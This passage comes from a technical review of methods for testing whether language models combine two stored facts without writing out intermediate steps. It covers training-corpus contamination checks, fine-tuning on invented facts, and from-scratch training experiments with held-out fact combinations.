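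The sample is also small, with 13 successes in 110 cases (12%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 19%), all from one model with 7 billion parameters. The dates of learning are uncertain too, because models forget facts and learn them again. Gottesman and colleagues' largest model lost about 5% of its most frequent facts between checkpoints. If learning is dated to the first correct answer, that answer may be a lucky guess. It is safer to require correct answers at several checkpoints in a row, and to check whether the order of learning is the same under both definitions.

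### Good questions that a corpus search discards

Two names in one document are weak evidence that the document connects them. In a large corpus, names meet by accident. If a head entity appears in 10,000 of the 4.8 billion documents and an answer entity in 5 million, the expected number of shared documents is

10,000 × 5,000,000 / 4,800,000,000 ≈ 10,

even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Such a pair would almost never pass. If the answer appears in only 50,000 documents, the expected number is about 0.1, and roughly 90% of unrelated pairs pass. The filter therefore favours rare names, whatever the model has learned. Since models generally recall rare entities less well, the surviving questions may understate how often a model combines familiar facts.

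A less strict filter would keep the shared documents and examine them. The experimenter could sort the questions into three groups: those whose composed fact is stated in some document, those whose names occur together without such a statement, and those whose names never occur together. A model that relies on direct associations should do better on the second group than on the third, once the groups are matched for fame and bridge type. If the model being tested does equally well on both, the strict filter has been discarding good questions unnecessarily.

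Searching for documents that contain both entities is also an imprecise way to check whether a model saw them together. Models are trained on sequences of limited length, so the beginning and end of a long almanac may never appear in the same sequence. Developers also often join unrelated short documents to fill a sequence, so the head entity can appear just before the answer entity even when no document contains both. Gottesman and colleagues avoided this by training only on sequences that each came from a single document. With an open model such as OLMo, an experimenter can search the training sequences themselves.

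### Statements that a corpus search misses

The opposite error is more dangerous because it leaves stored answers in the test. One cause is that names vary. A page can refer to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", so a search for the full name won't find every mention.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem by labelling mentions of entities throughout Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. For 66–80% of entities, searching by these labels found more genuine mentions than searching by name. Adding aliases to the name search produced many false matches. As the researchers looked at more results, the precision of the case-insensitive search fell to 27%, compared with more than 97% for the label search.

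Those false matches make aliases a bad choice for collecting documents about Buffalo, but they matter less when the goal is to prove absence. A false match removes one usable question, while a missed mention lets a contaminated one through, so a long list of aliases makes sense when there are plenty of candidates. Gottesman and colleagues also offer some reassurance about mentions that use pronouns, which a name search can miss. Among the most frequent facts, the model did better on those whose subject and answer more often appeared together under explicit names, and a name search is most likely to find those mentions.

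A search for documents that contain both names finds paraphrases that keep those names, but the simpler method of searching for the question's own words misses them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied programming problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a later open model from the same laboratory as OLMo. They collected training items that posed the same task as a test item in different words, then applied the filters that developers normally use. The best single filter removed 6.5% of these items. All the filters together removed 10.87% for one benchmark and 0.57% for the other.

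A short factual sentence can be worded in fewer ways than a programming task, but it can still connect two names without containing either. Any reader who knows the names can connect "Yoko Ono" with "Imagine" from the sentence "Lennon's widow attended a ceremony for his best-known song".

Translation creates similar gaps. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus of about a trillion tokens, machine-translated into 36 languages. Its creators warn that translated test questions can get past checks for overlapping text, and they didn't remove such questions from the released corpus. Many personal names stay the same in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so a search for head and answer would still find some translated pages. It would miss pages in Russian or Japanese unless the list of aliases included the local spellings.

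Synthetic training data are the hardest to rule out. A developer can have one model write millions of questions and answers to train another, without publishing any of them. If the questions are generated from Wikidata, they could include the same two-hop questions that a researcher builds from Wikidata, and no proxy corpus would contain them.

Developers' own precautions offer only partial protection. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a search for benchmark text that focused on midtraining, a late stage of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most near the end. The search covered the benchmarks in the developers' own evaluation suite, so it does not protect a private list of composed facts. The precautions can also fail for known benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in a dataset for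 the final stage of training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### Newer tools for searching training text

Several recent tools have made large corpora much easier to search. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index of 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025. Anyone can use it through a web page or programming interface, and it returns the number of exact matches within seconds. The crawls make it useful for models trained after the older corpora were collected.

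Its contamination test is less suitable for composed facts. The test cuts each question into 50-character strings and checks how many of them occur in the corpus. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" is 50 characters long, so it yields a single string, which matches only pages that contain the whole sentence. An experimenter would do better to retrieve every document that contains the rarer of the two names and search it for the other. This takes longer, because retrieving 3,000 bytes takes up to 4.5 seconds. Going through 1,000 documents one at a time could take more than an hour for a single question.

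*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's output instead. It finds passages of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B, it covers all 4.6 trillion training tokens, including the final stages that a proxy corpus leaves out. It works best on long answers. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of output, rounded up, and shows at most ten documents for each. For the answer "Yoko Ono", it would keep at most one passage and show ten of the many documents that mention her. If none of the ten connected her with the song, that would be almost no evidence about the rest.

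Liu, Blanton and colleagues also caution that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output. This applies to every search in this section. A model may not have learned a composed fact that appears in its training data, and it can infer an answer that it could also have recalled.

Methods that work backwards from the output generally work poorly when answers are short. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to report which dataset its answer came from, and compares this with a standard keyword search over the training data. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with very short answers, the keyword search identified the right dataset 0% of the time. Building source labels into training avoids the search, but does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

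Finding paraphrases requires a search by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues converted each piece of text into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar content. They took the closest matches for each test item and had a language model judge whether they were equivalent to it. An experimenter could use the same procedure to look for documents that state a composed fact in unexpected words. On one benchmark, though, the language model missed 30.4% of the training items that the researchers had classed as covering part of a test problem.

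Computing time limits this method more than accuracy does. The researchers embedded 260 gigabytes in about two days on eight high-end processors, and at that rate the 46 terabytes of Infini-gram mini would take nearly a year. They therefore used a random 1% of the early training data. A sample that small can show that duplicates are common, but it is weak evidence that a particular statement is absent. If 20 documents state the composed fact, the chance that a 1% sample contains any of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. The chance reaches 50% only when 69 documents state it.

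The labelled corpus of Gottesman and colleagues covers only Wikipedia, with 3.6 billion tokens, but the researchers trained 12 models on exactly this text and can list the training steps at which any two entities appeared together. They found that the number of times two entities appeared together predicted a model's accuracy on single facts better than the popularity of either entity did. An experimenter who needs to match questions for fame could use the number of shared passages as well as page views. However, the researchers' largest model has only 1 billion parameters and may combine few facts.

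### Pairing facts that nobody would combine

An experimenter can avoid most of this searching by choosing unusual combinations of facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are easy to find, but no one has a reason to write a sentence joining them. Numbers make such pairs easy to produce in bulk. Combining the ages at death of 1,000 people with numbered lists of elements, American states and award winners gives thousands of composed facts that no author has had reason to state.

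A model can still guess the answers to some strange questions, so Greenblatt followed several rules. Each template had to allow enough answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The same limit applied to guessing the intermediate number. Each step also had to require the model to retrieve something. "The 17th US president" fails because writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson in those words that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. No chain could use the same kind of step twice.

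A strict search for shared documents would reject many of these questions. Some document, perhaps an encyclopedia or a long list of quiz answers, probably mentions both Tesla and radon. The method instead assumes that nobody has connected the two through Tesla's age. That assumption is reasonable for one odd question, but it becomes weaker once people start to publish such questions. The Tesla example has been on the web since January 2026. For a related experiment, Greenblatt removed the questions from the public code and asked readers not to post them.

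Because a program generates the questions, an experimenter can draw new pairs for each model and keep them private. Comparing the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on published pairs of the same kind tests for leaked answers. With 300 questions in each group and accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±8 percentage points, so the comparison would detect widespread leakage but not a handful of memorized answers.

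Even on fresh pairs, a model may score higher because it has practised the format. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded items from a benchmark of written puzzles, at the rate they estimated for real training data. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points on other items from the same benchmark, though the models hadn't trained on versions of those items. Training on many questions about ages and atomic numbers could produce a similar gain. The model would still have to combine facts to infer each new answer, but its score would be a poor guide to how often it does so in ordinary text.

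Facts from unrelated fields usually have little in common except a number, so many questions that combine them use an age, a year or a count as the bridge entity. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year, its worst bridge type. A test built mainly on numbers could therefore miss much of what a model can do. Natural questions about countries cover that ability, but their head and answer are also the most likely to appear together in the training data.

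## Fine-tuning on invented facts

A corpus search can never prove that a model hasn't already learned a composed fact, but an experimenter can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. Fine-tuning, which continues a trained model's training on a small new dataset, can teach the model that a fictional Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text states that Russ's spouse was born in Showing or mentions Russ and Showing together, so the model can't have memorized the answer or a direct link between the two names. At most, it can learn that such questions call for a city and guess one. If it answers correctly more often than guessing would allow, without first writing out any intermediate steps, it has combined the two facts.

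Failure is much less informative than success, which proves that the model can chain facts in a single forward pass. A model that fails may lack this ability, or the problem may be how it was trained. Brief fine-tuning may store facts in a form that the model can recite but not use, the learning rate may be wrong, or the training data may contain too few examples of the task.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

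Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. For 450 of them, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with chain of thought and once without. These examples gave the model a reason to learn a general method of chaining facts. For the other 243 triplets, the model learned only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of every question, this came to

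450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580

pairs of questions and answers. The paraphrases help the model learn the fact itself rather than one sentence that expresses it.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Without chain of thought, all four stayed at chance. For Llama, leaving the two-hop examples out of training didn't change this.

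Accuracy can hide partial progress, because a correct city that rises from 200th place to fifth still counts as a wrong answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, and compared the loss on correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Suppose the model gives each of 243 possible cities the same probability. Its loss is then ln 243 ≈ 5.49 on both correct and shuffled answers. If it tripled the right city's probability to 3/243, or 1.2%, it might still prefer another city every time, but its loss on correct answers would fall by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 while its loss on shuffled answers would hardly change.

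Shuffling the answers gives a better baseline than the theoretical 5.49 because it keeps the same mix of cities. A model that has only learned which cities are common lowers its loss on the correct and shuffled answers equally. For Llama and Qwen, the two open models, these losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models had no measurable preference for the right city. This is stronger evidence of failure than accuracy could give, because even a score of 0 out of 243 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%.

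### Attempts to repair the chain

To test whether the facts had been in the wrong layers, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on the first facts (who is married to whom) using only layers 0–12, and on the second facts (who was born where) using only layers 12–24. They then trained all layers on the two-hop examples and repeated the sequence once. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with chain of thought.

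Their next attempt was to teach the model to find the bridge entity. They took the hidden state h after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge ("Russ's spouse"), and added a second term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss − c · ln p(e2 | h).

Here p(e2 | h) is the probability of the bridge entity when the model's output matrix converts h directly into token scores, and c sets the weight of the new term. A variant rewarded similarity between h and the model's input vector for the bridge entity's name.

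Neither version raised accuracy without chain of thought. The added loss reached zero on the training questions but remained near chance on the test questions. The first version's test loss was about 10, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, for the right bridge. The model had memorized the right bridge for each training question without learning to find one for a new question. Because this first step failed on the test questions, the experiment can't show whether the second would have worked. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the added term rewards the model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it.

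### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama did answer some of the held-out questions when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document, with the first fact before the second. This is weaker evidence of inference, because a shared document allows a subject-object shortcut from "Russ" to "Showing", which separate documents rule out. Balesni and colleagues suggest this shortcut as a reason for the improvement.

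Balesni and colleagues also put other text between the two facts. Details about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the loss remained lower than on shuffled answers. They take the lower loss as a sign of some two-hop reasoning, but a loose association could also produce it. A document about 11 couples mentions 11 cities, so a model that had learned only which cities appeared in the same document as Russ could have a loss as low as ln 11 ≈ 2.40 without knowing where Hay was born. A fairer baseline would be the other ten cities in the document, because the model should prefer Showing to them if it is inferring the answer, but not if it has learned only the loose association.

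In another test, the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them, and mixed the relevant triplet with ten others in random order. Llama again answered some questions correctly. A stored link can't explain this, because the model had never been trained on these names. But the model doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights in this test, since it can use attention to find both in the prompt.

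Some models fail even this easier task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were born in the same years, and asked a two-hop question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, which would mean solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. But the three larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested completed every two-hop chain in the prompt. An experimenter should run this test before fine-tuning, because a model that can't connect two facts in the prompt is unlikely to connect them from memory.

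### One invented fact and one real one

A model can also combine an invented fact with one it already knows. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo 7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then tested it on "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", which also requires the real fact that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In a second version, the invented fact was needed for the second step of the inference. The model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

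Feng and colleagues ranked the correct answer among all the answers in the test set, counting from zero. Before fine-tuning, the mean rank was between 9 and 10, about what a random ordering of 20 answers would give. They then fine-tuned the model with different layers frozen, meaning that training couldn't change them:

| Frozen layers | Mean rank, invented fact first | Mean rank, invented fact second |
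|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

In all these runs the model recalled the invented facts perfectly, so a recall test would not have revealed any difference. Facts learned in the earlier layers were useful mainly as a first step, and facts learned in the last eight layers mainly as a second step. However, the measure is lenient, because the model only has to prefer "Japanese" to the other answers in the set to score a rank of zero.

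These results suggest a flaw in the layer experiment by Balesni and colleagues. They put the second facts in layers 12–24 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, like OLMo 7B. In OLMo, facts learned without the last eight layers were nearly useless as second steps. If Llama works the same way, the experiment placed the two facts in the right order but still put the second one in layers that were too early.

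Balesni and colleagues thought the original design covered too narrow a range of entities, so they built 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each. One invented fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, so a two-hop question could ask who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time and tested it on 63 kinds of two-hop question. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers.

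This is their work's strongest evidence for latent inference. No one had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, so the model couldn't have memorized who created her favourite language. A tendency to name famous programmers wouldn't explain the result, because it would have lowered the shuffled loss as well.

The 20% understates how often the model combined facts that it had. If every correct answer came from a question for which it knew both facts, its success rate on those questions was

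0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 31%.

The assumption is that the model never answered correctly without knowing the second fact. Lucky guesses would make this false. Balesni and colleagues let the open models choose only among the answers in the test set, so with 20 different answers a blind guess would be right 5% of the time, or more often if several people shared an answer.

Dividing one average by another can also mislead when the datasets differ, as these did. Suppose a model knows 90% of the second facts in one dataset and answers 40% of the composed questions, while in another it knows 40% and answers none. The averages are again 65% and 20%, but the rates for the two datasets are 44% and 0%. It's better to calculate the rate question by question and report it for each dataset.

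*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a later replication, measured how much guessing contributes, using 18 sets of facts from the same benchmark with 1,380 composed questions. The last row of the table excludes questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, on the assumption that it could also recall the second fact for all of them.

| | Llama 3 8B, Balesni and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Shi | Qwen 2.5 7B, Shi |
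|---|---|---|---|
| Composed questions, before fine-tuning | – | 8% | 9% |
| Composed questions, after fine-tuning | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| Second fact alone | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| Simple ratio | 31% | 25% | 17% |
| Ratio without guesses | – | 15% | 4% |

For Llama, the corrected figure is (0.17 − 0.08)/(0.67 − 0.08) ≈ 15%. If the same 8% applied to the original experiment, its 31% would fall to 21%. Qwen gained only two points from fine-tuning, about the size of the sampling error, so one model's success shouldn't be taken as typical.

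Testing the model before fine-tuning also reveals clues in the invented names. In one example from the paper by Balesni and colleagues, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess that her country's capital is Helsinki without having learned anything about her. Assigning names to countries at random removes the clue.

### From a "curse" to a lesson about experiments

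Balesni and colleagues first released their paper in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". It still reports the failure with two invented facts, but the researchers no longer treat this failure as a general limit.

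Experimenters can wrongly attribute a correct answer to reasoning when it came from memorization or a shortcut (a spurious success), or attribute a poor result to a limit of the model when it came from an artificial experiment (a spurious failure). Someone who saw only the experiment with 693 triplets might conclude that models have to write down even simple reasoning, and that reading it is therefore a very reliable way to supervise them. The semi-synthetic results, which combine one invented fact with one real one, contradict that.

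Later papers still use the older name. Shi describes the 17% as a reproduction of the curse, although it is close to the 20% that Balesni and colleagues present as proof that the model has the ability. The two readings are compatible, because the model can sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but usually doesn't.

Training settings can easily produce a spurious failure. Feng and colleagues found that their models often combined facts only at certain learning rates, and they reported results for the rates that worked most reliably. That is reasonable for showing that something is possible, but an experimenter who wants to estimate how often it happens should choose the rate on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Balesni and colleagues used different settings for their two designs, with one pass over the invented pairs and 20 over the semi-synthetic facts, but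 in preliminary experiments neither the learning rate, the number of passes nor the paraphrases explained the gap between the designs' results. They leave open whether more two-hop examples per bridge entity would have helped, as earlier work on small models suggests.

Shi's work on changing individual facts shows how a model can answer correctly without reasoning. In one experiment, a model was taught a single altered fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then tested on two-hop questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 81–89% accuracy when the new object was the answer to the question, but only about 30% when it was the bridge. A model just trained to output "Japan" may output it whatever the question. In 25–56% of their errors when the new object was the bridge, the fine-tuned models gave the bridge as the answer, for example "Japan" when asked for a head of state. The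 same tendency produces a correct answer when the answer is Japan, so the higher score is poor evidence of reasoning.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) may be a counterexample to the failure with two invented facts. Wu, Das and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model who was whose mother and, in separate training sequences, where the children had studied. They then asked where a given mother's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% when the model learned both sets of facts together and 36% when it first went through the facts about mothers 20 times. Going through them 5, 10 or 15 times first made no difference.

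The scoring makes this hard to interpret. An answer counted as correct if the right university appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens, so the model could have written the child's name first or listed several universities. On a multiple-choice version with 100 options, accuracy was 14% after only five passes and 16% after the longest memorization. Both are far above the 1% expected by chance, but better inference should have produced a larger increase. Checking the outputs for the child's name, as Balesni and colleagues check for the bridge entity, and comparing the loss with that on shuffled answers would help resolve this.

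### Why a real bridge entity may help

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge entity in two incompatible ways. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when trained on the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and to start from "Hay" as an input when trained on where Hay was born. Without chain of thought, the model has to use the output representation as input for the next step, and nothing in the training guarantees that this will work. Writing the name down in a chain of thought avoids the problem. The researchers say they can't explain why the semi-synthetic design works even though fine-tuning there also teaches the bridge entity, such as Scala, as an output.

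Shi tested this idea with LEGIBLE, a method that adds a loss term to make the hidden state at the end of "Nadia's favourite language" resemble the original model's hidden state for "Scala" in a neutral sentence. Llama's accuracy on the composed questions rose to 49%, compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though training included no two-hop questions. The two kinds of bridge supervision that Balesni and colleagues had tried reached only 16–22% on the same questions. The second step evidently works much better when the bridge entity is represented in a form the model already uses.

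This may explain why two invented facts are harder to combine. A pretrained model already has a useful representation of Scala, and fine-tuning can sometimes lead the model to use it. The model has no representation of the fictional Hay, so LEGIBLE would have nothing to copy.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests how a model learns to use a fact in this way. They paired real cities with random animals and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" conclusions, or both together, could later draw such conclusions about new people. Models that learned the conclusions first did much worse, despite learning the same statements. Apparently a model learns to use a stored fact when it encounters a consequence of that fact in training. Ordinary text contains many consequences of facts about Tokyo.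 The new people in this experiment were also linked to cities that had already appeared in the training examples, whereas each test question by Balesni and colleagues involved a spouse who had never appeared in a two-hop example.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), also shows the importance of practice with particular entities. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, others only in single-fact biographies. For the second group, the models recalled up to 97% of single facts but answered only 1–2% of two-hop questions, whatever extra text about the first group the researchers added. For the first group, accuracy reached 76%. The 76% is weaker evidence, because some of the added texts gave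 the conclusion without naming the bridge, and the models could have stored it. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the second fact instead. In their small models, the upper layers could use a fact as a second step only if it had appeared in that role during training. Real facts about Scala may well have appeared that way, while the fact about Hay's birthplace had not. But John Doe's invented job as mayor of Tokyo hadn't either, and OLMo could still use it as a second step. The bridge entity was real in all the successful designs.

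A direct test would be to teach a model two invented facts about a real bridge entity in separate documents, for example that a fictional woman lives in Tokyo and that a fictional man is the mayor of Tokyo. If the model could then name the mayor of the woman's city, the trouble with Russ and Hay would be that the bridge was invented. If it couldn't, the more likely obstacle would be that both facts were new. The experimenter would need to teach many such pairs at once, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the only mayor it had learned.

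## Training from scratch with held-out combinations

Fine-tuning adds invented facts to a model whose earlier training nobody can fully reconstruct. Training from random weights removes that uncertainty because the experimenter writes all the training data. They therefore know which composed facts the data included. They also know whether each atomic fact served as the first or second step of a composed fact in training, which no corpus search can establish for a large closed model. In these experiments, how an atomic fact was used in training predicts success on held-out combinations better than whether the model can recall the fact.

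A program usually generates the facts at random, which also removes most shortcuts. If the answer is equally likely to be any of 2,000 entities, a blind guess is right 0.05% of the time, and the wording of a relation doesn't make any of them more likely.

### Four test sets from one small graph

Suppose a model trains on six atomic facts:

- Ann's boss is Ben.
- Eve's boss is Ben.
- Ben's friend is Cat.
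- Ben's teacher is Dan.
- Finn's boss is Ben.
- Ben's doctor is Gus.

Three facts lead to Ben and three start from him, so they form nine two-hop questions. The training data include three of these with their answers: Ann's boss's friend (Cat), Eve's boss's friend (Cat) and Eve's boss's teacher (Dan). The facts about Ann's boss, Eve's boss, Ben's friend and Ben's teacher therefore occur both on their own and inside two-hop questions, which makes them in-distribution (ID) facts. The facts about Finn's boss and Ben's doctor occur only on their own, which makes them out-of-distribution (OOD) facts.

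The remaining six questions make up four test sets. Each set has a two-letter name that shows whether the first and second facts, in that order, are ID (I) or OOD (O).

| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | Ann's boss's teacher (Dan) |
| OI | OOD | ID | Finn's boss's friend (Cat), Finn's boss's teacher (Dan) |
| IO | ID | OOD | Ann's boss's doctor (Gus), Eve's boss's doctor (Gus) |
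| OO | OOD | OOD | Finn's boss's doctor (Gus) |

The model has trained on both facts behind every test question but on none of the six composed facts. By the checks in the earlier sections, all six questions would be equally good tests of latent inference. (A real graph needs many doctors, or the word "doctor" alone would give away Gus.)

The sets differ greatly in size, so an experimenter has to score them separately. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used a graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and kept 5% of the 40,000 facts as OOD. Such a graph has about 800,000 two-hop questions, of which roughly 722,000 are II, 38,000 OI, 38,000 IO and 2,000 OO. One of the main runs trained on about 274,000 of the II questions. A model that got all the remaining II questions right and every OI, IO and OO question wrong would still score 85% on the held-out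 questions overall.

### Success long after memorization

In that run, an eight-layer transformer reached more than 99% training accuracy on both atomic and composed facts after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its best score on held-out II questions was 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. An experimenter who had stopped when training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the model could only memorize.

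The model never improved on OO questions, even after 2 million steps. The researchers didn't test OI or IO questions, so this experiment couldn't show which of the two facts caused the failure.

They explain both results by the number of facts the model has to store. If it memorizes every training answer, it must store 40,000 atomic facts and 274,000 composed ones. If it chains facts instead, it must store the atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy of those that serve as second steps in its upper layers, for a total of at most 80,000. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's weights during training, gradually favours the more compact solution. An OOD fact never serves as a second step in training, so training doesn't encourage the model to store a second copy of it.

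Several results fit this account. Stronger weight decay brought the improvement forward. So did a higher ratio of composed to atomic facts, which makes memorizing more expensive, whereas adding entities at a fixed ratio made little difference. With 18 composed facts per ID atomic fact, the model reached 96.7% on held-out II questions before it had finished fitting the training data. (At that ratio, training already covers about 95% of all II questions.)

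Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age, and these models did learn to use OOD facts. Neither lookup in a comparison depends on the other's result, so the model can retrieve both ages in the same layers and needs only one copy of each fact. In another variant, the last four layers shared their weights with the first four, so both halves stored the same facts. This model learned to answer OO questions, though much more slowly than II questions.

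### Practice as a second step

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested all four sets and found that the model learned in three stages. It first memorized its training data, then learned to answer II questions, and much later learned to answer OI questions. It consistently failed on IO and OO questions. The model could therefore eventually answer questions whose first fact it had not practiced combining with others, but not questions whose second fact it had not practiced combining.

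A more targeted experiment confirmed this. The researchers removed every training question that used certain atomic facts as the second step. The model then failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second step, although it could use them as the first step. Performance on other questions was unaffected. The more often a fact appeared as a second step in training, the earlier the model became able to use it in that position.

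Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry a year later. Their model reached perfect accuracy on II questions and later improved on OI questions, but stayed near chance on IO and OO questions. They built their data as Wang and colleagues had, took the test sets from Ye and colleagues, and also used an eight-layer model. The replication shows that the result is repeatable, but because the designs are similar, it provides less evidence about whether a different design would give the same result.

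Word order may explain why the first fact needs less practice. In these artificial languages, a question gives the head entity, then the first relation, then the second, as in "Finn's boss's doctor". A transformer's hidden state at "boss" depends only on the words up to that point, so it is the same whether the question ends there or continues. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step of the two-hop question. In "the doctor of the boss of Finn", the second relation comes first, so the hidden states for the single-fact and two-hop questions can differ. Running the same test in both word orders would show how much of the OI success depends on word order.

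Even with the favourable word order, Ye and colleagues obtained the OI success when 80% of the atomic facts were ID, but not at 50% or 30%. It also disappeared when they included the ID facts only inside two-hop questions and not as separate sentences. They call the success "illusory" because the model's representation of a bridge entity reached through an OOD fact only gradually comes to resemble the one it has already learned to use. That seems too harsh, because the model still reaches the answer by chaining two facts that training never combined, although it has practised the second step.

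In the same study, a model trained only on two-hop questions still learned to answer held-out II questions, though later in training than usual. In another run, the researchers removed some atomic facts from the training data but kept two-hop questions that depended on them, and the model could still state the missing facts. Passing the knowledge check by answering a single-hop question correctly therefore doesn't prove that the training text stated the fact.

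Researchers usually hold out a random sample of composed facts, which gives an II test. Success on this test rules out stored answers and shows that the model can form new chains from facts it has already used in chains, but not that it can use a fact it has only seen in isolation. Testing whether a model can draw conclusions from a newly learned fact also requires IO and OO questions.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compared seven kinds of hold-out. They trained models on questions about fictional people, such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?", and included every atomic fact as a single-hop question. From the two-hop questions they then removed one of the following:

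- a particular person in the first position;
- a particular first relation;
- a particular person as the bridge;
- a particular second relation or property;
- a particular first fact;
- a particular second fact;
- only the complete question.

Without chain of thought, the models could answer the held-out questions only in the last case. This result matches the earlier studies for the second fact but not for the first, since removing a first fact corresponds to an OI test. The mismatch is unlikely to come from stopping training too early, because training typically ran for about 10 million steps. But these models had at most 15 million parameters and were often near the limit of what they could store, which may have prevented the late improvement on OI questions.

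### Inferring the method from storage space

Johnston and colleagues also found a way to test for stored answers without held-out questions. Earlier work estimated that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If a model correctly answers more questions than it could memorize at that capacity, it must be using something more compact than a list of answers.

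Take 10,000 people with 17 relations each. Choosing one person out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Leaving out the people's names and other properties, the three possible methods need:

| Method | Facts to store | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every two-hop answer | 2,890,000 | 38 million | 19 million |
| Chain facts, with a copy for each step | 340,000 | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
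| Chain facts, with one copy for both steps | 170,000 | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |

A model with 3 million parameters that answers all these questions can't have memorized each answer separately. The measured capacities were most consistent with the model storing each fact twice when it answered without chain of thought, and once when it used chain of thought. A single copy would be expected if the model can write down the bridge entity and then look it up with the same layers it used for the first lookup.

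The measurement is rough. On single facts the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, and using that figure would raise the estimated sizes by 25%. That is much less than the factor of two between one copy and two, but the researchers also had to approximate how a model's errors divide between the two steps. The experimenter must be able to calculate how much information the training set contains, so researchers can't apply the method directly to a model trained on web text.

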